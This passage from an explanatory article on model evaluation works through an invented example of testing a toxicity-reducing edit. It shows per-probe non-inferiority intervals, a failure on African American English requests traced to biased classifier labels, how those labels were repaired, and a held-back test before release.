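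Official evaluators already use hidden data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private so that models can't be trained on them. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* program, which began in July 2026, tests models on data kept in a closed environment, although its first tasks involve images. Outsiders can't check whether hidden questions are fair, but the team can reduce this problem by publishing its method in advance and releasing the items after retiring them.

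### The results and the decision

Before training, the developer in our example adopts this rule:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The edit meets its target and passes every probe, including the held-back one | Release |
| Damage exceeds a margin, and a weaker edit avoids it while still meeting the target | Weaken the edit |
| Damage exceeds a margin mainly on text that the signal wrongly penalizes, and weakening doesn't solve it | Repair the signal |
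| The interval for a drop includes the margin | Test further |

The edit meets its target, as human raters judge 1.0% of 2,000 replies to provocative prompts to be toxic, down from 6%. The developer uses human raters because the classifier used to train the model would probably repeat its own mistakes. The table gives the invented results for the eight probes. Each interval is the drop plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, so its upper end is the confidence limit used in the non-inferiority test.

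| Probe | Before | After | Turned wrong | Turned right | Drop in points (interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE requests | 90.0% | 82.0% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 (5.3 to 10.7) | Fail |
| Identity mentions | 94.0% | 90.6% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 3.4 (1.4 to 5.4) | Unclear |
| Help with harassment | 88.0% | 86.4% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 1.6 (−0.5 to 3.7) | Pass |
| Sexual health | 91.0% | 90.2% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 0.8 (−1.2 to 2.8) | Pass |
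| Reclaimed words | 84.0% | 82.8% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 1.2 (−1.1 to 3.5) | Pass |
| Refusals under jailbreaks | 80.0% | 81.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | −1.0 (−2.4 to 0.4) | Pass |
| Mistaken users | 78.0% | 76.4% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 1.6 (−0.8 to 4.0) | Pass |
| Random requests | 93.0% | 92.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 0.6 (−1.3 to 2.5) | Pass |

This version can't be released because the whole interval for AAE is above the 5-point margin. An overall score would have looked acceptable, since the average drop across the eight probes is only 2.0 points.

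On the same requests in WAE, the comparison text, success fell by 1.0 point, from 92.0% to 91.0%, so the differential damage is 7.0 points. General damage therefore cannot explain most of the AAE loss. Neither can preference training itself, because the sham edit lowered the AAE score by only 0.6 points, so the toxicity labels are the most likely cause.

The developer tries weakening the edit first, because it takes the least work. At medium strength, the AAE drop is 4.6 points, but 2.9% of replies to provocative prompts are toxic. At light strength, the figures are 2.2 points and 4.1%. Neither version meets the 2% target, and the medium version's AAE drop is also too close to the margin to pass with 500 items.

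The effect on identity mentions needs more testing. If the true drop is 3.4 points, the evaluator would need about 1,800 items for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5 points. The evaluator must set the number of items beforehand, because adding a few at a time until the edit passes would raise the risk of a false pass. Here, the developer has to change the edit anyway, so saves the larger test for the next version.

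To repair the signal, the developer scores harmless AAE replies with the classifier and finds that it often rates them as toxic. AAE speakers review every training pair in which the classifier rejected an AAE reply, and reverse the label where that reply was harmless and better. People also review the pairs that mention identity groups. The developer then repeats the training with the corrected pairs.

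Repairing the model edits it again, so every test has to be repeated with new items. Raters judge 1.3% of its 2,000 replies to provocative prompts toxic, with an upper limit of about 1.7%, so the edit still meets its target. On 500 new AAE requests, the drop is 1.4 points, with an upper limit of 3.5. On 1,000 new identity tasks, it is 1.2 points, with an upper limit of 2.6. The model also passes the other six probes.

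The separate team then runs its held-back AAE conversations for the first time. The drop is 2.2 points, with an upper limit of 4.5, just inside the 5-point margin, so the developer releases the repaired version. If the upper limit had been above 5, the developer would have had to delay the release even though the repaired version had passed all eight known probes.
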